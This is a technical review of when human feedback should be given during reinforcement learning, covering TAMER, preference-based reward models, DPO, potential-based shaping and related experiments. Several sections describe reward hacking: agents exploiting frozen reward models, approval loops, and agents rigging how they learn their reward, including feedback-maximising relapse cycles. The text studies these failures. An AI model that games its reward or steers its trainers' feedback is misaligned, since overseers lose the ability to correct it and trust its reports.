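Across all participants, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between conditions. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people who had taught their agents to clear more than ten lines per game, because an agent that still plays badly can't visibly misbehave. Among these people, trainers whose agents responded to them gave somewhat more feedback than trainers whose agents always chose the best move. But the two groups had just 10 and 16 people, and the difference was only marginally significant.

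Despite the extra feedback, both kinds of misbehaving agent played significantly worse, across all participants, than the agents that had always chosen the best move, in tests of what they had learned. Knox and colleagues suggest that the feedback may have concerned the wrong moves, since judgements of mediocre and bad moves don't help an agent choose between the best two. They also suggest that the misbehaviour may have frustrated the trainers and made their feedback worse. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but the first would also be a reason to doubt the value of early feedback, much of which concerns moves that a competent agent would never consider.

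Another experiment by the same team is more encouraging about collecting feedback from recordings. The team told 27 people they were teaching an agent and 30 others they were critiquing a recording of one. The two groups gave feedback equally often, and their agents learned to play about equally well. People can apparently give useful feedback without believing they are teaching. However, in both groups the agent was learning live from the person's feedback, so all of that feedback concerned its current behaviour.

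### What happens when the feedback stops

Situations that nobody has judged are a greater danger when a learned reward is all the agent has. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the task reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A reward model learned to assign a reward r̂ to each moment so that the totals predicted these choices:

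P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / [exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)]

If the rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.73. The agent then learned to maximise r̂.

Comparisons partly avoid the shifting standards in the dog experiment, because a person judges both clips at the same time. Christiano and colleagues also found that people answered more consistently when they compared clips than when they scored them. But comparisons give no information about situations that appear in neither clip, so the researchers normally kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training.

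In one test, all the comparisons were instead collected at the start. A program chose between the clips, always picking the one with more true reward, so human error could not explain the outcome. Agents trained this way performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same sequence of moves in endless volleys.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the situations an agent encounters change as it learns. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so its clips probably show many lost points and very few winning shots. Those clips would teach the reward model that missing is bad but little about how to win. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

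In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", Christiano et al. collected 500 of the usual 5,500 comparisons for Atari games from an untrained agent, then asked for them less often as training went on. The rate of requests halved after 5 million frames and fell to an eleventh of its initial value after 50 million. They also trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new behaviour would carry enough weight. Knox and Stone's eligibility module, which reduces the influence of older teaching, serves a similar purpose.

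In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, spread throughout training. They then froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This model had already received feedback on skilled play, so fixed feedback should have worked better in this test.

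The new agent, whose reward model was frozen, did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still receiving feedback. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward it received from the model rose sharply while its actual score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model overrated. If feedback had continued, someone could have marked this behaviour down as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues also saw similar temporary drops in score during ordinary training, but the failure persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

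Feedback collected throughout one agent's training is therefore not always enough to train another. The new agent behaves differently as it learns and may find errors in the feedback model that the first agent never encountered. Xiao and colleagues reused feedback in Bowling and it still worked for new agents, but those agents also learned from the game's score, which limited how much they could gain by exploiting a mistake in the feedback model.

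Ibarz and colleagues also found a problem that more feedback didn't solve. Their human annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model then assigned high reward to being in these places, and the agent got stuck there, repeating fruitless behaviour. One would expect this if people praise progress and the agent treats their praise as a permanent reward.

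Both Atari studies are old, and both replaced task reward with human feedback, so their failures bear less directly on TAMER+RL. A Pong agent that also learns from the score has an incentive to stop volleying and win the point, especially as the influence of Ĥ fades. Nayak and colleagues' vehicle is less protected from such failures because the weight on its frozen reward model never fades.

### Over-optimising a reward model

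Researchers call the pattern in Hero over-optimisation. Policies with higher predicted reward are better up to a point, after which the agent raises the prediction by exploiting the reward model's errors. Suppose a reward model is accurate to within 1 point on familiar behaviour but may be wrong by up to 10 points on unfamiliar behaviour. An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward will tend to find unfamiliar behaviour that the model overrates by nearly 10 points.

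In RLHF for language models, developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. It maximises

expected predicted reward − k × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's distribution of responses differs from that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 0.1, one extra point of predicted reward is worth an increase in the divergence of up to 10.

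Christiano and colleagues kept the feedback up to date as the agent's behaviour changed. The penalty instead keeps the behaviour close to what the feedback covers, if people judged responses from a similar model. A developer can then use a fixed set of judgements more safely, but the penalty discourages improvements that require a large change in behaviour.

Collecting new feedback reduces over-optimisation without restricting the model so much. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined training in rounds, in which developers retrain the reward model with updated feedback and then optimise the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but performance gains also shrank. Starting every round from the original policy was reliable but left less room for optimisation. When the starting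 policy was chosen in other ways, training often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. New feedback can therefore come too late if the developer continues from a policy that is already over-optimised against a poor reward model.

### Collecting preferences once or from the current model

Language-model developers can also skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Developers can also collect new "on-policy" pairs between rounds of training by having the current model write the responses and a person or another model choose between them.

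Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared fixed and new preference pairs over two rounds of DPO. The fixed pairs came from the public UltraFeedback collection. The preference model PairRM chose the better response in every pair, fixed or new, so differences in the results could not come from different judges. The scores below are the length-corrected percentage of a model's answers that beat reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

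| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, fixed pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, model's own pairs | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed pairs, then fixed pairs | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed pairs, then own pairs | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own pairs, then fixed pairs | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own pairs, then own pairs | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

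Llama-3 always gained more from its own pairs than from fixed ones. In the first round, its own pairs raised its score by 9.5 points, three times as much as the fixed pairs did. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from fixed pairs as from its own in the first round, but after that it gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and only 3 from more fixed ones. Phi-2 always did at least slightly better with fixed pairs, but its scores are all so low and so close together that they are weak evidence.

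Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. At first a model needs varied examples, and fixed pairs written by other models supply them. Later it needs high-quality examples, and its own responses become more useful. This seems plausible for Zephyr. If a weak model writes two poor answers, choosing the better one reveals little about what a good answer looks like. Once the model can write good answers, a comparison between two of them helps it learn the distinctions it still gets wrong.

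Unlike Sun and colleagues, researchers usually find that on-policy data work better. In *CroCo* (2026), for example, a study of preference training across languages, the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, its gains reached at most 1.7 points and were often close to zero or slightly negative. Yet aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. That may be right, but responses good enough to improve a small model may still be too weak to improve one three times its size. Even so, preference training on aya-3B's responses did better than ordinary fine-tuning on them.

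These experiments test the effect of where the responses come from, and only indirectly the effect of when the feedback is given. A fixed collection can contain better answers than the model could write itself, which is rarely true of a TAMER trainer's early feedback on a beginner. Where such a collection exists, Zephyr's results support using it first and then judging the model's own responses. Zephyr would have scored almost 10 points lower if it had continued with the fixed pairs.

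### When the agent influences what it learns

Continuing feedback also carries a risk, because the agent's behaviour can influence the feedback people give. Knox and colleagues programmed their Tetris agents to play worse when the trainer's attention lapsed. An agent might also learn on its own that some actions lead people to give feedback that is more convenient for it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that try to maximise their reward function while still learning what it is. It describes the learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, based on everything the agent has done and observed. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it ends up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about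 the world, so that the agent can discover the reward function but can't affect it.

Their example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent, whose answer determines the child's reward function. The reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because success as a doctor is harder to achieve. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and who wants the most reward, will ask the mother. The process is riggable because the child learns nothing by asking and only picks the easier reward function.

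Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career follows. Asking the mother is then worth 9 and asking the father 10 under the banker function, and 0 and 1 under the doctor function. Asking the father is better under both, but the child still asks the mother, because the child compares 9, for asking the mother and becoming a banker, with 1, for asking the father and becoming a doctor.

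If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child gets the same answer from either one. In an intermediate case, the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to give either answer. Which parent the child asks then makes no difference on average, so the process is not riggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice still determines the answer. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent can exploit even this weaker kind of influence in some tasks.

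In another experiment, agents trained on a small grid where a parent's answer determined whether the agent should collect money or a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", so the stethoscope was the right choice. But until the agent asked, the learning process treated both careers as equally likely, which gave collecting the money an expected reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent therefore learned to collect the money without asking. Under the correct reward function it scored −0.1, while an agent that went straight to the stethoscope scored 0.9.

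Something similar can happen with a human trainer, even if nobody lies or is deceived. Suppose a trainer gives feedback relative to the dog's recent behaviour, as in the Mechanical Turk experiment. The dog now behaves well and receives about 0 for each trip. If it relapses, the trainer gives −4, and when it recovers, the trainer gives +6. A dog that maximises its total feedback would keep relapsing and recovering, because each cycle adds 2 to its total. These numbers are only illustrative, but Knox and colleagues found that trainers gave more reward than punishment in all the conditions they tested. With perfect advantage feedback, the dog in this example would gain nothing from the cycle, because the penalty for relapsing would equal the reward for recovering.

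The risk depends on what the agent maximises. TAMER and COACH don't add up expected future feedback, so their agents gain nothing by behaving badly now to earn praise later. In TAMER+RL, the agent may also influence the guidance it receives, but this doesn't change the task reward or make the task easier. An agent that maximises the sum of task reward and live human reward, as Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen agent did, lacks these protections.

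One way to prevent rigging is to fix the reward function before the agent can affect it. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. If the reward will instead be written down an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. A sequential schedule with a frozen reward model resembles the sealed envelope, except that the reward model may contain errors the agent can exploit, as in Hero.

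Armstrong and colleagues' main remedy is a counterfactual rule, under which the agent maximises the reward that people would have written in the envelope if they had never turned it on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery gives it no information about what they would have written. In the grid, the researchers defined the correct career as the one the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed route to the mother. An agent with this rule had no reason to avoid the question or to choose a more convenient parent. The paper also includes an algebraic method that makes a process unriggable, though that alone does not rule out every kind of influence.

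The counterfactual is easy to calculate in a grid with two parents. With a real trainer, the agent would need to predict what the trainer would have said about behaviour that never occurred, and the designer would have to define exactly what counts as asking and answering. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that an uninfluenceable process requires people to work out a great deal in advance, and that a process people can modify while the agent is running "will almost certainly be riggable".

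This conflicts with the advice from the Atari experiments to keep people involved during training, although Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote both Atari papers and this analysis. Frozen reward models failed with agents that were not built to fail, whereas the examples of rigging come from small problems that Armstrong and colleagues designed to show it, with no human teachers. For agents like those in the Atari experiments, outdated feedback is therefore the better-documented danger. Rigging should become more likely as agents get better at predicting how people will react to them. Armstrong and colleagues left open whether a learning process could be "almost unriggable" and still easy for people to correct while the agent learns.

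## Whether good guidance lasts and bad guidance fades

When feedback is only guidance, useful teaching should survive once the agent starts learning from task reward, and the trainer's errors should not lower the agent's final performance. These goals conflict, because an agent that keeps everything it was taught also keeps the mistakes, while one that quickly discards it may lose good advice before using it. A trainer who is still present can repeat a lost lesson or withdraw a wrong one, but under a sequential schedule the trainer is gone by then, so the learning algorithm has to separate good advice from bad.

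### Approval loops

A trainer can do lasting damage without approving of a bad action. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). In a similar example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a football agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

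A small example shows how this happens when a designer adds a fixed Ĥ to the reward. Suppose a robot has to carry a plate from a table, through a doorway, to a sink. Every move costs 1 point and the move that reaches the sink earns 10. The trainer approves when the robot moves from the table to the doorway, so Ĥ is 1 for that move, and gives no signal for the others. With β = 3, the robot receives:

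- table to doorway: −1 + 3 = 2
- doorway back to table: −1
- doorway to sink: −1 + 10 = 9

With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the sink is worth 2 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91. Walking back and forth between the table and the doorway for ever is worth

(2 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.8

so the robot never delivers the plate. The trainer could have prevented this by disapproving of the return journey as strongly as they approved of the outward one. But people tend to give more reward than punishment, and many would see no need to comment on a harmless step back.

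In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) found such loops when they added feedback to the reward in two simple video games. In Frogger, agents could get stuck in endless loops if the reward for approval was greater than 1 and the feedback was rare or unreliable. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until an approaching ghost drove it away.

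### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't create a profitable loop. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains potential when it enters a promising state and has to give it back when it leaves. Over the first three moves of an episode, the discounted extra rewards are

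[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T moves the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to 0. If the task ends, the designer makes the first term 0 by setting the potential of every final state to 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because it depends only on the starting state. The extra reward therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

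In the plate example, let the potential be 3 in the doorway and 0 at the table and the sink. Moving to the doorway adds 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 to the reward. Moving back subtracts 3, which is worth 2.97 after one step of discounting, so the potential adds nothing to a round trip. Going on to the sink also subtracts 3. The robot loses the same amount whichever way it leaves the doorway, so the loss doesn't affect whether it goes on to the sink or turns back. The direct route is worth (−1 + 2.97) + 0.99 × (9 − 3) = 7.91, the same as under the task reward alone.

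As long as final states have zero potential, the guarantee holds however wrong the other potentials are. If dropping the plate also ended the episode, and the designer gave that outcome a potential of 20 instead of zero, the robot could collect almost 20 points by dropping it and never lose them. The 2026 method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this guarantee to take its potentials from a model that interprets images, without a person checking them.

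Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary. Any other extra reward may make a suboptimal policy look best in some task, unless the designer can assume more about that task. A fixed Ĥ(s, a) usually does not have this form. It rewards an approved action every time the agent takes it, and nothing later subtracts that reward.

### How much teaching a potential can hold

Potential-based shaping ensures that bad guidance fades, but it doesn't guarantee that good guidance lasts. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why. He compared an agent that receives the extra reward F with one that doesn't, but whose Q-values start higher by the potential Φ(s) in each state s. Given the same experiences, both agents make the same changes to Q at every step. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their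 choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. His proof covers agents that store Q in a table. For these agents, the potential is only a starting estimate, which experience gradually replaces.

A good starting estimate can still save a lot of time. If Φ(s) equals the highest return the agent can expect from s, every state has an optimal value of 0 under the shaped reward, which makes learning easy. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent crossed a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the value of a square as its distance from the goal divided by −0.8, so a square 8 moves away had a potential of −10.

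A designer with a map can calculate such numbers, but a trainer's approvals don't provide them. This is why the potential Knox and Stone derived from Ĥ had so little effect in mountain car.

Later researchers tried to solve this by giving potentials to actions as well as states. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed an algorithm that learns such a potential from any kind of advice while the agent is learning the task. They claimed that the advice could not change the optimal policy if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. A potential that depends on the action shifts the values of the actions in a state by different amounts, so the agent has to correct for it when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the potential's initial value for this correction,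 when they should have used its current value.

Behboudian and colleagues showed the mistake's practical effects by testing the algorithm on a grid of four squares with an adviser that rewarded every move away from the goal. The original version never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. The corrected version did, but when the adviser was good, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The correction adds the latest potential, which differs from the earlier potentials that shaped the reward. With good advice, this difference counted against the advised actions.

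The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during learning, which matters if the trainer is still teaching. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved this for rewards of the form γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). The reward must use the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it. If the trainer raises the doorway's potential from 3 to 5 after the robot enters, the reward for leaving still subtracts 3.

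This is easy to get wrong in agents that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports that the cancellation fails if a program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential for the state it left. Recalculating both with the current potential avoids the problem, but then the agent has to learn from stored rewards that change with every update. The theorem covers which policies are optimal, not how quickly or steadily an agent finds one.

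### What fading repairs and what it discards

Knox and Stone's action biasing can't create approval loops of this kind, because it never adds approval to the reward. But with a constant β, it can still make the agent permanently worse. If β is 2 and Ĥ is 1.5 higher for the wrong action, the agent keeps choosing that action as long as it adds less than 3 time steps, even once Q is accurate. Reducing β to zero removes the error, provided the agent still tries the alternatives often enough to learn their values.

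Fading can also end an approval loop. In the plate example, walking back and forth beats delivering the plate only while β is above about 2.2. With Knox and Stone's decay of 2% per episode, β would fall below that after 16 episodes. But a robot that keeps walking back and forth never finishes its first episode, so β never falls if it is reduced only between episodes. A designer who adds Ĥ to the reward should either limit the length of an episode or reduce β at every time step.

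Behboudian and colleagues proposed their own fading method, PIES, after finding that the corrected potentials did not help. PIES resembles action biasing, except that the agent adds up the advice it expects to receive in the future instead of considering only the next action. The weight on this sum starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches 0. On the grid of four squares, agents with PIES found the shortest route despite the bad adviser. They also learned a little faster with the good one, and the benefit was clearer on a larger grid and on cart pole.

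The best speed of fading depended on the quality of the advice. Of the four settings that Behboudian and colleagues tried on the small grid, removing the influence over 5 episodes worked best with bad advice, and removing it over 50 worked best with good advice. They could match the speed to the quality of the advice because they had written the advice themselves. A designer with a new trainer doesn't know how good the advice is, and a designer who knew it was bad could discard it instead of fading it.

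A fixed schedule also reduces β in every situation, including those the agent has not yet encountered. Suppose the trainer taught a robot what to do when a plate slips, and no plate slips until episode 200. If β falls by 2% per episode, it is down to 1.8% of its starting value by then, and the robot has to learn by trial and error, breaking plates in the process. Good advice keeps its effect after β fades only where the agent has already acted on it and recorded the result in Q. In mountain car, every episode passes through much the same positions, so Knox and Stone's agents had many chances to do this.

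### Treating feedback as evidence

Griffith and colleagues replaced the schedule with a calculation of how much the feedback is worth. In their method, Advise, each "right" or "wrong" from the teacher is evidence about whether an action is the best one in that state. Let C be the teacher's consistency, the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of approvals of the action minus the number of disapprovals. The probability that the action is right is

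C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, the probability that the action is right is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here, and each disapproval divides them by 4. Three approvals therefore make the odds 64 to 1, as do five approvals and two disapprovals. For a less reliable teacher with C = 0.55, three approvals give a probability of only 0.65. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and the probability is always 0.5.

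Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind for each state, so approval of one action is also evidence against the others. The weight of action a becomes

C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

and dividing by the total over all actions turns these weights into a policy, π_F. The agent meanwhile learns from task reward with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. By drawing many samples from these distributions and counting how often each action comes out highest, it estimates the probability that the action is best. This gives a second policy, π_R. The agent multiplies the two:

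π ∝ π_R × π_F

Suppose a state has two actions, left and right, and the teacher has approved of left three times and has not commented on right. The feedback then favours left by 64 to 1. Early in learning, task experience might give left a probability of 0.3 and right 0.7. Multiplying the two gives 0.3 × 64 for left and 0.7 × 1 for right, so the agent goes left 96% of the time. If the teacher was wrong, experience might eventually reduce the 0.3 to 0.001. The agent then goes left about 6% of the time, and less often as it gathers more evidence against left.

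Making the influence of guidance depend on the agent's experience in each state, rather than on elapsed time, lets good guidance last and bad guidance fade. Correct advice about a slipping plate keeps its full weight until a plate slips, because the agent has no experience yet that could contradict it. Wrong advice loses influence in the states where the agent has learned from task reward that it is wrong.

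However, Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right action and that random noise sometimes reverses the label. A teacher with a mistaken belief will give the same wrong label every time. After ten such approvals at C = 0.8, the odds in favor of the wrong action are about a million to one, and the agent needs equally strong evidence from task reward to reject the advice. Changing standards cause a similar error. If a trainer praises a dog's detour while it is learning and stops once it can do better, Δ stays positive because silence doesn't change it.

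### Tests with a sparse and inconsistent teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a 5 by 5 version of Pac-Man with two food pellets and one ghost, and on a 4 by 4 version of Frogger with two cars and two water hazards. The teacher was a program that knew the best action in every state, so the researchers could control how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct. They compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, all using the same Bayesian Q-learning. The table gives the total reward over 300 episodes relative to learning without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A negative number means the agent would have done better alone.

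| Feedback | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| After 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| After every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
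| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Advise did best with rare but correct feedback, and it did no measurable harm when the feedback was barely better than chance. Unreliable feedback hurt control sharing most, because when control sharing uses the teacher's policy, that policy alone chooses the action. Action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man with moderately good feedback. Griffith and colleagues attribute this partly to action biasing's stronger push towards the goal.

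The comparison favours Advise because it received the true value of C, while the other methods used settings that Griffith and colleagues had chosen for perfect feedback. When they varied the reward that action biasing assigned to approval, larger values worked better with more consistent teachers. In Pac-Man with 55% correct feedback, the best value they tried was zero. As with PIES, the designer would have to know how good the teaching was to choose the setting.

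Advise also needs an estimate of the teacher's consistency, C, but this depends only on the teacher, whereas a good fading rate also depends on how long the task takes to learn. On a larger version of Frogger, with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, the three other methods barely helped because their influence faded before the agent had learned much. Advise still helped with the same estimate of C. When the true consistency was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 happened to speed up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially if feedback is rare.

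A program replaced the human trainer in these tests, and its labels always referred to the action the agent had just taken. Advise also counts labels separately for every state, so teaching in one state has no effect in other states. That works on a small grid, but a real trainer can't label 33,360 states one at a time. Ĥ generalises between similar states, but it doesn't provide the counts the formula needs.

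### Losing performance at the switch

All these methods keep the advice apart from what the agent learns from task reward, or at least let the designer remove it. A designer can instead use the teaching to pre-train the agent's own Q-values or policy, and then let task reward adjust them. The agent starts out competent, but the first updates can damage what it learned from the teacher, and it has no separate copy. If that happens, performance drops just after the switch to task reward.

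The fullest evidence on this drop comes from studies of agents that first learn from demonstrations or from stored records of earlier attempts. These studies do not use approval signals, so their results apply to TAMER only to the extent that the drop has the same causes there.

One cause is that the pre-trained values are on the wrong scale. If a designer pre-trains Q to equal Ĥ in mountain car, every value lies between −1 and 1, whereas the true values are around −100. These starting values are optimistic, so following good advice lowers the estimate for the advised action and makes untried actions look better. Such a mismatch may have contributed to the poor results when Knox and Stone trained Q on a multiple of Ĥ.

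Values that are too low also cause problems. Methods that learn from stored records are often designed to underestimate values, because an agent can't test its guesses about actions that the records don't contain. Suppose such a method assigns −300 to the good action and −400 to an untested one, when their true values are −105 and −200. Once the agent starts acting, it tries the second action and raises its estimate for that action to −200. Since this is higher than −300, the agent abandons the better action until it has corrected the estimate for that one too.

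Cal-QL, which Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by keeping the estimates for the learned policy at or above the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the records. If that policy took 150 steps, the estimate for the good action can't fall below −150, so the agent no longer switches to another action when it finds that action is worth −200. It could still switch to an action worth −130, but that would be an improvement on the behaviour in the records. Nakamoto and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

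Another cause is that the agent soon reaches situations the teaching did not cover. Zhang and colleagues describe how errors compound in agents that copy an expert's actions. A small error takes the agent somewhere the expert never went, where it makes a larger one. A method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) has the expert show the right action in the states the agent visits, then retrains the agent on all the demonstrations so far. This requires the expert to come back, as under a simultaneous schedule, but it also keeps the early lessons in every round of training.

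### Keeping the teaching data

DQfD, a method for Atari games by Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2018), first pre-trains the agent only on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person's play. The agent then plays for itself and stores its own experience alongside the demonstrations. When the storage is full, new experience replaces the agent's older experience but never the demonstrations, so later updates continue to include them.

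DQfD updates Q from the rewards in the recorded demonstrations, just as it does with its own experience. It also learns to keep the Q-value of the demonstrated action above those of all other actions by a set margin. Without the margin, the values of actions that the person never took would be unconstrained, and the agent could choose an overestimated action as soon as it started to play. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games. It eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 of them.

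The two uses of the recordings treat the teacher's errors differently. A record that a person moved left, lost a life and scored nothing is true however badly the person was playing, and the agent can learn from it to avoid that move. The margin treats the person's choice as correct. Since DQfD applies the margin to the recordings throughout training, the method never fully meets the second demand, and an agent could keep favouring a mistake in a state the recordings cover. A designer could reduce the margin's weight over time while keeping the recordings as ordinary experience.

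In Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL, the robot also keeps learning from human data. Half of the examples in each update come from the operator's demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's recent experience. This fixed share keeps the human examples in use even as the robot's own experience comes to outnumber the 20 or 30 demonstrations many times over. Because the robot learns from the human examples through task reward, it can still find a faster way to do the task.

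Storing a very large set of earlier data takes a lot of space and may not always be necessary. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) started from a pre-trained policy and first let it act for a short time without changing it. They then discarded the old data and trained the agent on the experience from this warm-up and everything it collected afterwards. They argue that the old data mainly protect the agent during the first updates, when it has little experience from its own policy, and that a short warm-up can do the same. This works only if the pre-trained policy can act safely and reasonably well from the start.

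Keeping human data is also less attractive when the agent can practise without limit. Zhang and colleagues cite Go, where a program that learned entirely by playing against itself beat an earlier one that had first learned to imitate expert players. This shows that early human guidance is not always needed for the best final performance. Because the programs also differed in other ways, the result does not prove that imitation held the earlier one back.

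For an agent trained by approval, the equivalent of DQfD's recordings is the record of its actions and task rewards during the teaching session. The agent can learn from this record indefinitely without preserving any of the trainer's mistakes, while Ĥ fades or competes with experience as in Advise. Whether the rewards exist depends on the schedule. A simultaneous learner has received a task reward for every step the trainer commented on. A robot that practised dishwashing in a simulator that can't predict breakages has no such rewards, so after the switch its only record of the teaching is the trainer's opinion.

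## Human preferences and verifiable rewards in language models: separate stages or one mixture

Developers of language models also combine human judgements with a task reward. People usually give their judgements beforehand, and a reward model trained on those judgements scores the language model's answers during training. The task reward comes from a program that checks whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Training with this task reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers can train on preferences and verifiable rewards in separate stages or mix both in one stage.

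In either case, people have normally finished giving feedback before the model starts learning from verifiable rewards, so both options resemble Knox and Stone's sequential learning. As in TAMER+RL, training on a second reward can undo what the model learned from the first. For example, a model's answers may become harder to read as it gets better at maths. Letting the influence of feedback fade is no longer a solution, because human preferences are now part of the objective and not just guidance: people who use a chatbot want clear and helpful answers as well as correct ones.

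A mixed stage usually gives each answer only one of the two rewards, with the answer checker scoring maths problems and the reward model scoring requests for advice. The models below all learn with versions of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's mean more likely. A common version divides each answer's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct answer then counts as (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73 and a wrong one as −0.58.

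Doubling every score from the reward model would change nothing in this version. Developers therefore don't have to convert approval into units of task reward, which Knox and Stone did when they chose β for action biasing. Developers still have to decide what share of the prompts to give each reward.

### How a second stage can undo the first

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, x. Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Let the loss on preferences be x² and the loss on maths be (x − 1)².

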